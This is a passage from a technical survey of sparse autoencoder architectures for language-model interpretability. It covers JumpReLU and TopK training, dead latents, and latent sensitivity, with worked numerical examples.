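The auxiliary reconstruction disappears, and the L1 penalty gives way to the quantity that it stood in for, the number of active latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

When the directions are at right angles, switching off a latent with score s adds s² to the error and removes a penalty of λ, so the best threshold is √λ. *AbsTopK* (2025) generalizes this by showing that, in the same setting, ReLU and JumpReLU each exactly minimize squared error plus a sparsity penalty, with a different penalty for each.

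With λ = 1, the threshold is 1.0. It keeps the 3.0 on "the" and the 5.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 1.5 on "Canada", all without shrinkage. The total squared error is again 0.46.

Counting latents can also change which directions have the lower loss. At λ = 1, the L1 loss is lower for the diagonal mixtures of d₁ and d₂ (14.11) than for the original directions (15.21), while the L0 loss is lower for the originals (5.46 against 5.80). At λ = 4, however, even the L0 loss is slightly lower for the diagonals (18.43 against 18.71), because dropping a latent now reduces the penalty enough to offset a fairly large error.

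### Training through a step

The new loss brings back the problem that a count has no useful slope. For example, raising θ from 1.00 to 1.01 changes neither token's code, because neither has a score between those values.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed that the average loss over a large dataset does have a slope, because some inputs will have scores between 1.00 and 1.01. They derived it exactly:

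slope of the average loss = (A − λ) × p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the density of the latent's scores at the threshold, which reflects how many inputs have scores close to it. A is the average increase in squared error from switching the latent off on those inputs. When the directions are at right angles, A is θ². If λ = 1 and the threshold is 0.5, A is 0.25, the slope is negative, and training raises the threshold. If the threshold is 2, A is 4 and training lowers it. The two effects balance at a threshold of 1.0, where A equals λ.

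A batch of a few thousand inputs rarely contains a score exactly equal to the threshold θ, so the method estimates the density there from nearby scores. It counts the scores inside a window of width ε centred on θ, which is a form of kernel density estimation. With θ = 1.0 and ε = 0.2, the window runs from 0.9 to 1.1. If 41 of 4,096 scores fall inside it, about 1% of the batch, the estimated density is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05.

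Software implements this with a straight-through estimator. The SAE computes its output with the true step, but the training program substitutes an artificial slope when it works backwards to calculate gradients. If the score lies inside the window, the slope with respect to θ is −1/ε for the count of active latents and −θ/ε for the latent's activation. Outside the window, both slopes are 0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proved that averaging the resulting gradients over a batch gives exactly the window estimate of the true slope. They used a flat window, but triangular and bell-shaped ones worked about as well.

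In this version, only the thresholds receive a gradient from the sparsity penalty. The encoder weights and the dictionary are trained only on the reconstruction error.

The width of the window matters more than its shape. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report that a narrow window makes the estimate so noisy that thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. A wide window biases the estimate, which gives good sparsity but worse reconstructions. They chose a width of 0.001, after scaling the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1.

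That value does not suit all data. For artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used a window of 1.0 and initial thresholds of 1.0. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that activations differ so much in scale between models and layers that SAE training becomes highly sensitive to its settings. Dividing the activations by their overall standard deviation made training stable. The paper's design, BiJumpReLU, trains a threshold in the same way but also lets a latent take strongly negative values.

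The estimator also works for other penalties. For example, Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the count with λ(L0/target − 1)² to aim for a particular L0, and the trained SAEs came close to their targets. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested the same penalty while adding random noise to the encoder scores. With a target of 256, L0 fell to 203 and 122 at the two highest noise levels and was 30% above the target at a lower one. Such a penalty can therefore steer L0 toward a target but doesn't guarantee it, whereas OpenAI's TopK design fixes L0 by construction.

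### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on the residual stream, attention output and MLP output of Gemma 2 9B at three depths. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At a given L0, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions consistently harmed its predictions less than using Gated reconstructions. JumpReLU was as good as TopK or slightly better. It also takes less compute to train than either, since it doesn't need the second reconstruction used in Gated training or the sorting of scores used in TopK.

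Five people judged whether each of 405 latents from 81 of these SAEs was mostly monosemantic, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" without knowing the SAE's design. The ratings were similar for all three designs, but 135 latents per design were too few for the study to detect a small difference.

In the automated study, Google's Gemini Flash model wrote explanations for 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, then used them to predict the latents' activations. On average, the predictions correlated slightly better with the true activations for JumpReLU latents than for Gated ones, but this difference was far smaller than the variation among latents of the same design. An SAE with random weights did much worse, though still better than chance. Gemini made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, which made the test more lenient.

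JumpReLU's main drawback was that its SAEs, like TopK SAEs, had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret. Both studies sampled latents uniformly, so they would have picked up few of them, since they made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, or at most 78 latents. But 78 latents that each fire on a tenth of tokens would account for about eight of the active latents on an average token, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100.

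### Latents that fire on too many tokens

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced these latents to the penalty. L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so an L0 penalty controls their average but not how they are spread. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. If the frequent latent reduces the error more than the 50 do, training will favour it.

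Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Writing pᵢ for the share of tokens on which latent i fires, the penalty has the form

λ × Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With p₀ = 0.1, the latent that fires on half of all tokens now costs 3λ, while the 50 rare latents together cost only 0.55λ. Training can use this penalty because the straight-through estimator provides a slope for each latent's frequency as well as for the total.

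The change largely eliminated latents that activate very frequently in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty but still compared favourably with the TopK and Gated SAEs.

Smith and colleagues weighted each latent's automated interpretability score by how often the latent fired. Without this weighting, an SAE could score well with thousands of simple, rarely active latents, even if a few unintelligible ones accounted for most of the activations. On the weighted score, SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to beat those trained with the standard one, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

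The team was unsure whether the change was an improvement overall. Some frequent latents may represent real features that nobody has yet understood. The penalty might also split one obscure latent into several rarer, equally obscure ones, which would improve the frequency figures without making the SAE easier to interpret.

### Anthropic's training recipe

DeepMind's method was hard to use outside the company. *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a post from later in 2025, describes runs in which L0 barely responded to λ until the SAE had seen about a billion tokens. The method never worked in the post's tests on a small artificial model. One likely reason is that only the thresholds responded to the penalty, and each learned only from the few scores inside a very narrow window.

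The recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025, written up by Tom Conerly and colleagues, keeps the JumpReLU function and changes most of what surrounds it:

| | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Anthropic, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity term | λ × number of active latents | λ × sum of tanh(4fᵢ‖dᵢ‖) |
| Parameters that learn through the artificial slope | Thresholds only | All that affect the scores or thresholds |
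| Window width, as a share of a typical vector's length | 0.001 | About 0.03, for vectors of 4,096 numbers |
| Cost for inactive latents | None | Small |
| Period over which λ rises to its full value | First 10,000 steps | Whole of training |

The tanh term is a steeper version of the penalty that Anthropic had tested in 2024. For a decoder direction of length 1, activations of 0.4, 1.5 and 5.0 incur penalties of about 0.92, 1.00 and 1.00, so the term causes little shrinkage. Unlike a count of active features, it has an ordinary gradient for weak activations, which reaches the encoder weights. The encoder can therefore learn to lower scores that are not worth keeping, rather than relying on the threshold to rise above them.

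The penalty on inactive latents, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, is meant to prevent dead latents. A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training on the squared error alone doesn't change it. The pre-act loss is larger for inactive latents with higher thresholds, so it pushes those thresholds down until some inputs exceed them. Its coefficient is only three millionths, because most latents are inactive on any given input and their penalties add up. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful. The recipe also sets the encoder offsets so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start of training, which gives most latents a training signal.

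Anthropic published the recipe without benchmarks and had not tested every choice separately. The later post partly fills this gap. It reports that L0 responded to the penalty much as in an L1 SAE, without a long delay, and that the method worked on artificial models, where it tended to settle near the correct L0. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, its latents also did better at sparse probing than those of BatchTopK, a relative of TopK, when L0 was high. These results come from one author and a few models, but they suggest that much of JumpReLU's reputation for difficulty came from the original training method.

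### Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Most researchers who use JumpReLU SAEs download them instead of training their own. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024, with SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different L0 values. They have between about 16,000 and 1 million latents and were trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Few academic groups could repeat the project. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that it used more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and it stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

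The evaluation also shows why explained variance is not enough to measure an SAE's quality. SAEs on the residual stream explained about the same share of variance as those on attention and MLP outputs, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions more than replacing attention or MLP outputs did. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because the residual stream carries everything the earlier layers have computed, while a single attention or MLP block adds only a small part of it.

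The successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025, according to Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). It covers every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both original and chat versions. Besides SAEs, it includes transcoders, similar networks that predict an MLP's output from its input.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the JumpReLU function and the window of 0.001 but uses a new sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with the square of the distance between L0 and a target, so with a target of 50, an L0 of 40 is penalized as much as one of 60. A second penalty acts on latents that fire too often, and a strong version of it eliminated all latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. For the chat models, the team started from the SAEs for the original models and continued training on the chat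 models' responses to user prompts.

In automated tests on the 1B model, frequent latents were slightly less interpretable than rare ones, which supports the decision to penalise them. SAEs with a higher L0 reconstructed the activations better, and their interpretability scores did not differ significantly. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most purposes. It adds that training used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which is meant to reduce feature absorption. Because several things changed between the two releases, a difference between them cannot be attributed to any one change.

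*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used JumpReLU for a large set of SAEs on the Qwen3 models, citing Gemma Scope's results and JumpReLU's slight advantage over Gated and TopK SAEs.

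## A fixed number of active latents: OpenAI's TopK autoencoder

An L1 penalty and a learned threshold control the number of active latents indirectly, through a coefficient λ that researchers have to tune. A more direct method is to choose k in advance and, for each input, keep only the k latents with the highest scores. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) introduced this rule for small image datasets, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4 in 2024.

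### The k-sparse autoencoder

Makhzani and Frey wanted sparse codes without the slow search that sparse coding requires for each input. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty were faster, but some penalties only made each hidden unit rarely active across the dataset, which doesn't guarantee a sparse code for any given input. Their k-sparse autoencoder computes every hidden unit's score in one matrix multiplication. Its only nonlinear step is to keep the k largest scores and set the rest to zero, and it then reconstructs the input from the result.

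They also proved that a single pass finds the right units under certain conditions. Suppose an input is an exact sum of k unit-length directions with positive strengths, and let μ be the largest overlap (dot product, ignoring its sign) between any two directions in the dictionary. The k highest scores then belong to the right directions if

kμ ≤ weakest strength / (2 × strongest strength)

On "Canada" without its weakest latent, the strengths are 5.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 1.5. The right-hand side is then 0.15, so no two directions may overlap by more than 0.0375. A wide dictionary can't meet this condition. Among any 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, for example, at least one pair overlaps by 0.041 or more. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the selection may still be right, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

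The choice of k changed what the units represented. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, units trained with k = 100 responded to small fragments of strokes, while units trained with k = 40 responded to longer strokes. With k = 10, the patterns were too large to divide the digits into parts. A simple classifier trained on the codes misclassified 2.10% of digits with k = 10, 1.35% with k = 25 and 1.54% with k = 40, compared with 7.20% when it used the raw pixels.

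### The TopK rule and its gradients

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI adopted this rule in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* under the name TopK:

- Activation: fᵢ = sᵢ if sᵢ is among the k highest scores, and 0 otherwise
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

With k = 2, the running example keeps 3.0 and 0.4 on "the" and 5.0 and 4.0 on "Canada", all unchanged. The cutoff, or lowest score kept, is therefore 0.4 on "the" and 4.0 on "Canada". Gao and colleagues point out that this amounts to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly k latents pass. Because the threshold isn't trained, TopK needs no artificial slope.

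A selected latent's activation equals its score, so gradients pass through it unchanged. An unselected latent's activation stays at zero when its score changes slightly, so the gradient is zero. Each input therefore trains only the shared offset b and the encoder rows and decoder directions of its k selected latents.

On "Canada" with k = 2, the reconstruction lacks 2.5, 1.5 and 0.4 along d₃, d₄ and d₅. The gradient of the error with respect to a decoder direction dᵢ is −2fᵢ(x − x̂), so gradient descent moves d₁ and d₂ slightly towards the missing part. It does not change d₃ and d₄, although activating their latents would remove nearly all the error. If the same features often occur together, the selected latents can come to represent mixtures of them.

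### Comparisons with earlier designs

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with the ReLU SAE, the Gated SAE and ProLU, a threshold design closely related to JumpReLU. With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower error at a given L0 than ReLU or ProLU and was comparable to Gated. Its lead over ReLU grew with dictionary width.

OpenAI also replaced activations in GPT-2 small, a public language model, with reconstructions from SAEs with 131,072 latents. At a given L0, TopK's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than those of the other designs. They also did less harm when the squared errors were equal, so TopK's remaining errors seem to affect the predictions less. In a later comparison on Gemma 2 9B, however, Google DeepMind found JumpReLU as good as TopK or slightly better.

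Another experiment tested whether TopK avoids shrinkage. The researchers froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the strengths that gave the lowest error. In ReLU SAEs, the best strengths were higher on average than the encoder's, which is what shrinkage would cause. In TopK SAEs, they were no higher on average, and the adjustments were smaller. Using the best strengths reduced the error in both designs but only narrowed the gap between them, so avoiding shrinkage explains only part of TopK's advantage, as with the Gated SAE.

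The evidence that TopK latents are easier to interpret is mixed. Gao and colleagues automatically described latents with short patterns of tokens. These patterns captured over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with slightly more false positives. This suggests that TopK removes many weak, stray activations, although the method can describe only simple latents. In a blind comparison of 100 latents from TopK, Gated and L1 SAEs, Anthropic found no discernible difference in interpretability.

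Anthropic found that TopK produced more latents that fire often. In its SAE with k = 20, 54 latents fired on over 1% of tokens, compared with 13 in an L1 SAE and 8 in a Gated SAE, both of which had nearly twice the L0. The problem grew as k rose. With k = 100, dozens of latents fired on over 10% of tokens, and most of these seemed uninterpretable.

### Scaling to GPT-4

Because k fixes L0, researchers can change the width of a TopK SAE without also changing its sparsity. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the unexplained share of the variance, where m is the width:

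exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln m − 0.042 ln k ln m) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The first term shrinks as the SAE gets wider, and the second does not depend on width. With 131,072 latents, the formula gives 0.22 + 0.20 = 0.42 for k = 32 and 0.16 + 0.18 = 0.34 for k = 128. Doubling the width reduces the first term by about 11% when k = 32 and 14% when k = 128. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the number of dimensions.

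The second term surprised the researchers, since a wide enough dictionary can reconstruct anything. They tentatively suggest that part of each activation vector is close to unstructured noise, which extra latents barely help to reconstruct. In a test on pure random noise, the error fell far more slowly with width than on GPT-2's activations.

OpenAI trained its largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, for 40 billion tokens on activations from five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Replacing those activations with the SAE's reconstructions scored 98.2% on a lenient scale where replacing them with zeros scores 0%, but it raised GPT-4's prediction loss to that of a model trained with only about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The team ran short of computing power before the SAE stopped improving, and reported that many of the GPT-4 latents' activations were not yet adequately monosemantic.

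### Dead latents

With k = 2, only the first two latents in the running example are ever active. If "the" and "Canada" were the whole dataset, the other four would be dead, including the third, which has a score of 2.5 on "Canada". Since a dead latent's weights don't change, it can become active again only if the other latents' scores fall or a change in the offset b raises its score.

Makhzani and Frey observed this in 2013. When they began training with k = 15, a few units came to represent groups of similar images early on, and further training reinforced those units while the others stayed unused. To prevent this, they started with k = 100, so that nearly every unit had a chance of being selected, and lowered k steadily to 15 over the first half of training.

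The problem is worse in wide SAEs. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens, and without remedies up to 90% of latents met this definition. They reduced the number mainly in two ways. They started each latent's encoder row pointing in the same direction as its decoder direction, and they added an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which works as follows:

1. Calculate the part of the activation vector that the main reconstruction misses, e = x − x̂.
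2. Select the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and use them to produce a reconstruction ê of that missing part.
3. Add ‖e − ê‖²/32 to the loss.

On "Canada" with k = 2, this would train a dead third latent to supply the missing 2.5. As its score rises, the latent can start to rank among the top k on some inputs and learn from the main loss again. AuxK adds about 10% to the compute used in training. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

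Earlier remedies for dead latents included resampling, which periodically resets them towards directions the SAE reconstructs poorly, and ghost gradients, a forerunner of AuxK. In April 2024, Anthropic wrote on its Transformer Circuits Thread that it needed neither, because raising the L1 penalty gradually at the start of training left under 1% of latents dead. This did not solve the problem at every scale, and Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet still had many dead latents.

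*Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text retrieval, measured the effect of AuxK on an SAE with 9,216 latents. With k = 64, AuxK cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38. Raising k also helped. Without AuxK, 1,296 latents were dead at k = 128 and 374 at k = 256. But AuxK is not always enough. In *SynthSAEBench*, two types of SAE related to TopK still had many nearly dead latents when L0 was as low as 15.

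### Activation outliers as a cause of dead latents

The number of dead latents also depends on the model the SAE is trained on. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on several models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

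They traced the difference to positions in the activation vector that hold a large, nearly constant value on every input. Suppose one position is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. That position adds 10 to the score of a latent whose encoder weight on it is 0.01, and subtracts 10 if the weight is −0.01. The first latent will fire on every input and the second on none, whatever values the other positions hold.

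More generally, with μ now standing for the average activation vector, each score before offsets is the sum of a fixed part and a part that varies with the input:

wᵢ·x = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of outliers by γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. When γ is high, the fixed part dominates, so nearly half the latents start with negative scores on every input, and most of the others never outrank the few that point along μ. For an SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64, their formula implies that about 98% of latents are dead before training starts when γ is 15, roughly its value in AlphaFold3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, those with higher γ tended to have more latents that never reached the top k (rank correlation 0.89).

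AuxK does little for latents whose scores are always negative, because it passes the scores through a ReLU, which gives these latents no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) found the same problem and replaced AuxK's ReLU with a leaky version that lets a small negative value through. This restored the gradient in a test on artificial data.

Simon and colleagues removed the cause by starting the offset b at the center of the activations, which cancels the fixed part. This reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, a protein model. The SAEs also learned better features. On ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one with 8,192 latents captured 73.

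Gao and colleagues had already centered their activations in this way, but they did not explain when centering matters. On Evo1, a model of DNA, 73% of latents still started out dead after centering. Four of the activations' 4,096 principal components accounted for 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those directions could reach the top k. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction solved this.

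### The cost of a fixed count

Even when every latent works, TopK gives simple and complicated inputs the same number. In the running example, this has a large effect:

| k | Cutoff on "the" | Cutoff on "Canada" | Squared error for "the" | Squared error for "Canada" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 0.30 | 24.66 | 24.96 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0.14 | 8.66 | 8.80 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.05 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
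| 4 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

With k = 2, the second latent kept for "the" has a score of only 0.4 and reduces the error by 0.16. For "Canada", TopK drops latents with scores of 2.5 and 1.5, so "Canada" accounts for 8.66 of the total error of 8.80. The JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 1.0 had an average L0 of 2.5 and an error of 0.46. TopK with k = 3 uses more latents on average, but its error is over five times as large. At k = 2, moving one active latent from "the" to "Canada" would cut the total error to 2.71. Designs that share a budget across inputs use this idea.

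Gao and colleagues call the fixed count "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain the average number of active latents. Their results on GPT-2 small suggest that some inputs need more latents than others. Tokens later in a passage were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present by then. The two latents that fired most often tracked how far into the passage a token was, and TopK seemed to cut off their weaker activations. A fixed count also makes each latent depend on the others. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) notes that a latent can switch off only because others have higher activations.

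The loss in a real model may be much smaller than in the example. Gao and colleagues replaced the fixed count in trained TopK SAEs with one threshold for all inputs, so that the count could vary. The error was about the same as with a fixed count when the average L0 was at or below the training k, and higher when it was above. Letting the count vary during training might still help, because these SAEs had learned their directions and scores under a fixed count.

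### Training for several values of k

A user may want fewer than k active latents for a short explanation, or more for an accurate reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues changed k after training, a small increase reduced the error, but a larger one made the reconstruction substantially worse. They describe this as overfitting to the training value of k.

This can happen when directions overlap, but not in the running example, where they are at right angles and each extra latent can only help. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (⅔, ⅔, ⅓) have scores of 3, 3 and 4 for the vector (3, 3, 0). With k = 1, the rule keeps the third latent and the squared error is 2. Keeping two latents raises the error to 9, and keeping all three raises it to 16, because the extra latents duplicate what the third already supplies. Training an SAE only with k = 1 does not penalize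 these larger errors, since the loss never includes a reconstruction from two or three latents.

Multi-TopK, Gao and colleagues' remedy, adds the loss at a second, larger budget:

loss = L(k) + L(4k)/8

Here L(k) is the squared error when the SAE keeps k latents. If k is 32, the training loss also includes the error from reconstructing each input with its top 128 latents, at an eighth of the weight. This extra term was enough to make the error keep falling as more latents were kept, across the whole range tested. Keeping a fixed number of latents and keeping all those above a single threshold also performed almost equally well at every L0, so a user could choose either. However, the error at k itself was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK.

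*Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to every budget from 1 to 128. Its method, HierarchicalTopK, adds the selected latents to the reconstruction one at a time, strongest first, and averages the squared errors measured after each addition. Using only every eighth budget worked just as well. On Gemma 2 2B, one HierarchicalTopK SAE matched or outperformed TopK SAEs trained separately for k = 32, 64 and 128, so Multi-TopK's worse performance at its main budget is avoidable. The HierarchicalTopK SAE's automated interpretability score was almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, whereas ordinary TopK SAEs tended to be less interpretable at the larger k.

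A penalty can still help, even though TopK was meant to make penalties unnecessary. In *Beyond the Hard Budget*, Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026) trained TopK SAEs on image models with an L1 penalty on the scores that miss the cutoff. The penalty doesn't apply to the latents selected on that input, so it doesn't shrink them directly. Reconstruction quality stayed about the same, and the images that activated each latent became more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.47 on one image classifier with k = 32, but the gains were much smaller on two other models. A different penalty, which favors concentrating the scores in fewer latents, made reconstruction less sensitive to changes in k after training.

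## What happens to latents near the TopK cutoff

Because TopK keeps the k highest scores, a change in one latent's score can switch another latent on or off. In the running example with k = 2, the scores for "the" are 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the second latent is active. If the third latent's score rises to 0.45, the second switches off, even though its score is still 0.4.

A small change in scores can also cause a large change in activations. Suppose a different context lowers the second score from 0.4 to 0.35 and raises the third from 0.3 to 0.36. The second latent's activation then falls from 0.4 to 0, and the third's rises from 0 to 0.36.

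A latent's margin is how far its score must move, with the other scores fixed, before the latent switches on or off. For an active latent, it is the latent's score minus the highest score not selected. For an inactive latent, it is the latent's score minus the cutoff, which gives a negative number. On "the", the first three latents have margins of 2.7, 0.1 and −0.1. On "Canada", the second latent has a much larger margin of 1.5.

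In a trained SAE, the scores around the cutoff can be almost equal. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* reports a median gap of 0.0001 between the lowest score kept and the highest score dropped, in an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 256. Whether this matters depends on how much scores vary between inputs with the same meaning.

### Latents that disappear under a paraphrase

A researcher who finds a latent that fires on harmful requests may want to know whether it fires on all of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a latent's sensitivity as the chance that it fires on texts similar to the ones that activate it. They had GPT-4.1-mini write such texts for latents from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for automated interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of their new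 texts. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples. The failures therefore seem to come from the latents, not from poorly written texts.

Huang and colleagues applied a narrower version of this test to TopK in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*. They had GPT-4o paraphrase short texts, checked the paraphrases by hand, and counted how often a latent active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. To separate the effect of k from that of width, they trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three widths and three values of k, using three random seeds for each.

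The effect was largest for rare latents, which the study defines as those that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of activation vectors:

| Setting | Sensitivity of rare latents, averaged over the other setting |
|---|---|
| k = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Raising k lowered sensitivity by about 15 percentage points, while width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved as k rose, and in the widest SAEs the mean squared error fell from 1.35 at k = 32 to 0.89 at k = 128. Choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have selected the SAEs with the least reliable rare latents.

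Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to near-ties at the cutoff. Scores far down the ranking tend to be close together, so a larger k puts the cutoff where many latents have nearly the same score. The share of texts with a score gap of less than 0.01 at the cutoff rose from 10% at k = 32 to 54% at k = 128.

A latent's margin on the original text also predicted whether it would drop out on the paraphrase. In SAEs with 12,288 latents and k = 128, the researchers sorted the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. In one case, "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" became "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers", and a latent fell from 128th, the last place within the budget, to 155th.

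The 94.1% probably overstates how often an active latent is lost. The groups seem to include every latent in the top 128, and some of those had negative scores, which this SAE's ReLU sets to zero anyway. But the drop rate fell steadily across all eight groups, and margins also predicted dropouts at six other layers of GPT-2.

### Does a larger k make latents less reliable?

The running example suggests instead that the average margin falls because a larger k admits weaker latents. With the scores fixed, raising k can only increase the margin of a latent that is already active. The first latent on "the" has a margin of 2.6 at k = 1, 2.7 at k = 2 and 2.8 at k = 3. The second latent becomes active at k = 2 with a margin of 0.1, which lowers the average.

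Part of the drop from 0.645 to 0.497 may therefore come from counting weak activations that a smaller budget would have excluded. Raising k also makes the average latent fire more often, so the group between 0.5% and 5% may not contain the same kinds of latents at each k. Retraining for each k changes the scores as well, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern in 29 Gemma Scope SAEs, which use JumpReLU. Sensitivity rose slightly with L0 and fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. Smaller SAEs of seven types, including TopK, showed similar but noisier trends.

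The two studies tested different activations. Tian and colleagues took ten of each latent's 15 examples from its strongest activations and favoured stronger ones when choosing the other five. Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations. A larger budget should make strong activations in particular safer, which could explain why the trends differ, but neither study tests this.

In the paraphrase experiment, the researchers averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before measuring sensitivity, although the SAEs had been trained to reconstruct single-token vectors. In a separate check, rare latents that were active on a text stayed active on its paraphrase 69% of the time, but they were also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text 45% of the time. The averaging is a likely cause of the 45% rate, which is surprisingly high for latents that fire on at most 5% of single-token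 vectors. The results may not describe how the same latents behave on individual tokens.

*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs learn incorrect features when L0 is set incorrectly, including when it is too low, so k should not necessarily be as small as possible.

### Training latents to keep their rank

Training the SAE to leave a wider gap at the cutoff is evidently not enough to keep the same latents active. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the share of texts with a very small gap fell from 54% to 27%, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.585 to 0.428.

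Their more successful method, pairwise rank stabilization, acts on the order of the latents. During training, it compares each text with a paraphrase and adds this term to the loss:

λ × average of max(0, γ − (sᵢ′ − B))

Here sᵢ′ is the score, on the paraphrase, of a latent that was active on the original text. B is a smooth average of the scores of the latents ranked just below the cutoff on the paraphrase, and γ is a target margin of 0.01. The term is zero if sᵢ′ exceeds B by at least γ. Otherwise it pushes sᵢ′ up and the scores averaged in B down. The best version computed B from the eight latents closest to the cutoff.

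Rank stabilization raised the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, on 856 texts not used to design the method. Reconstruction error rose by about 1%. The gain was 12.3 points on the texts used to choose the settings, so testing on those alone would have overstated the improvement.

Part of this gain may come from making latents more active in general. In the check that used unrelated texts, the method raised the share of latents that stayed active on the true paraphrase by 6.5 points, but also raised activity on the unrelated paraphrase by 5.5 points. In a separate audit, few rare latents became common ones. The effect also varied between models, with a gain of 1.7 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B and a loss of 0.8 points on Gemma 2 9B.

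### Predicting what one latent does to the next layer

Small changes in scores also matter for experiments on a network. To learn what a latent does, researchers often set its activation to zero and look at which latents change in an SAE one layer later. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) did this with five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M. Zeroing a single latent changed the set of active latents in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Even reducing its activation by a tenth changed the set in 19% to 25% of cases.

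Rerunning the network gives the exact effect of one such intervention, while an attribution graph estimates the effects of many at once. Each connection in the graph is the derivative of a score in the next layer with respect to an earlier latent's activation. Multiplying this derivative by the size of the intervention gives the predicted change in the score.

The usual method, which Li calls the standard graph, adds these predicted changes to the latents that were already active and leaves all others at zero, so it misses every latent that switches on. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted changes to all the scores and then applies TopK again.

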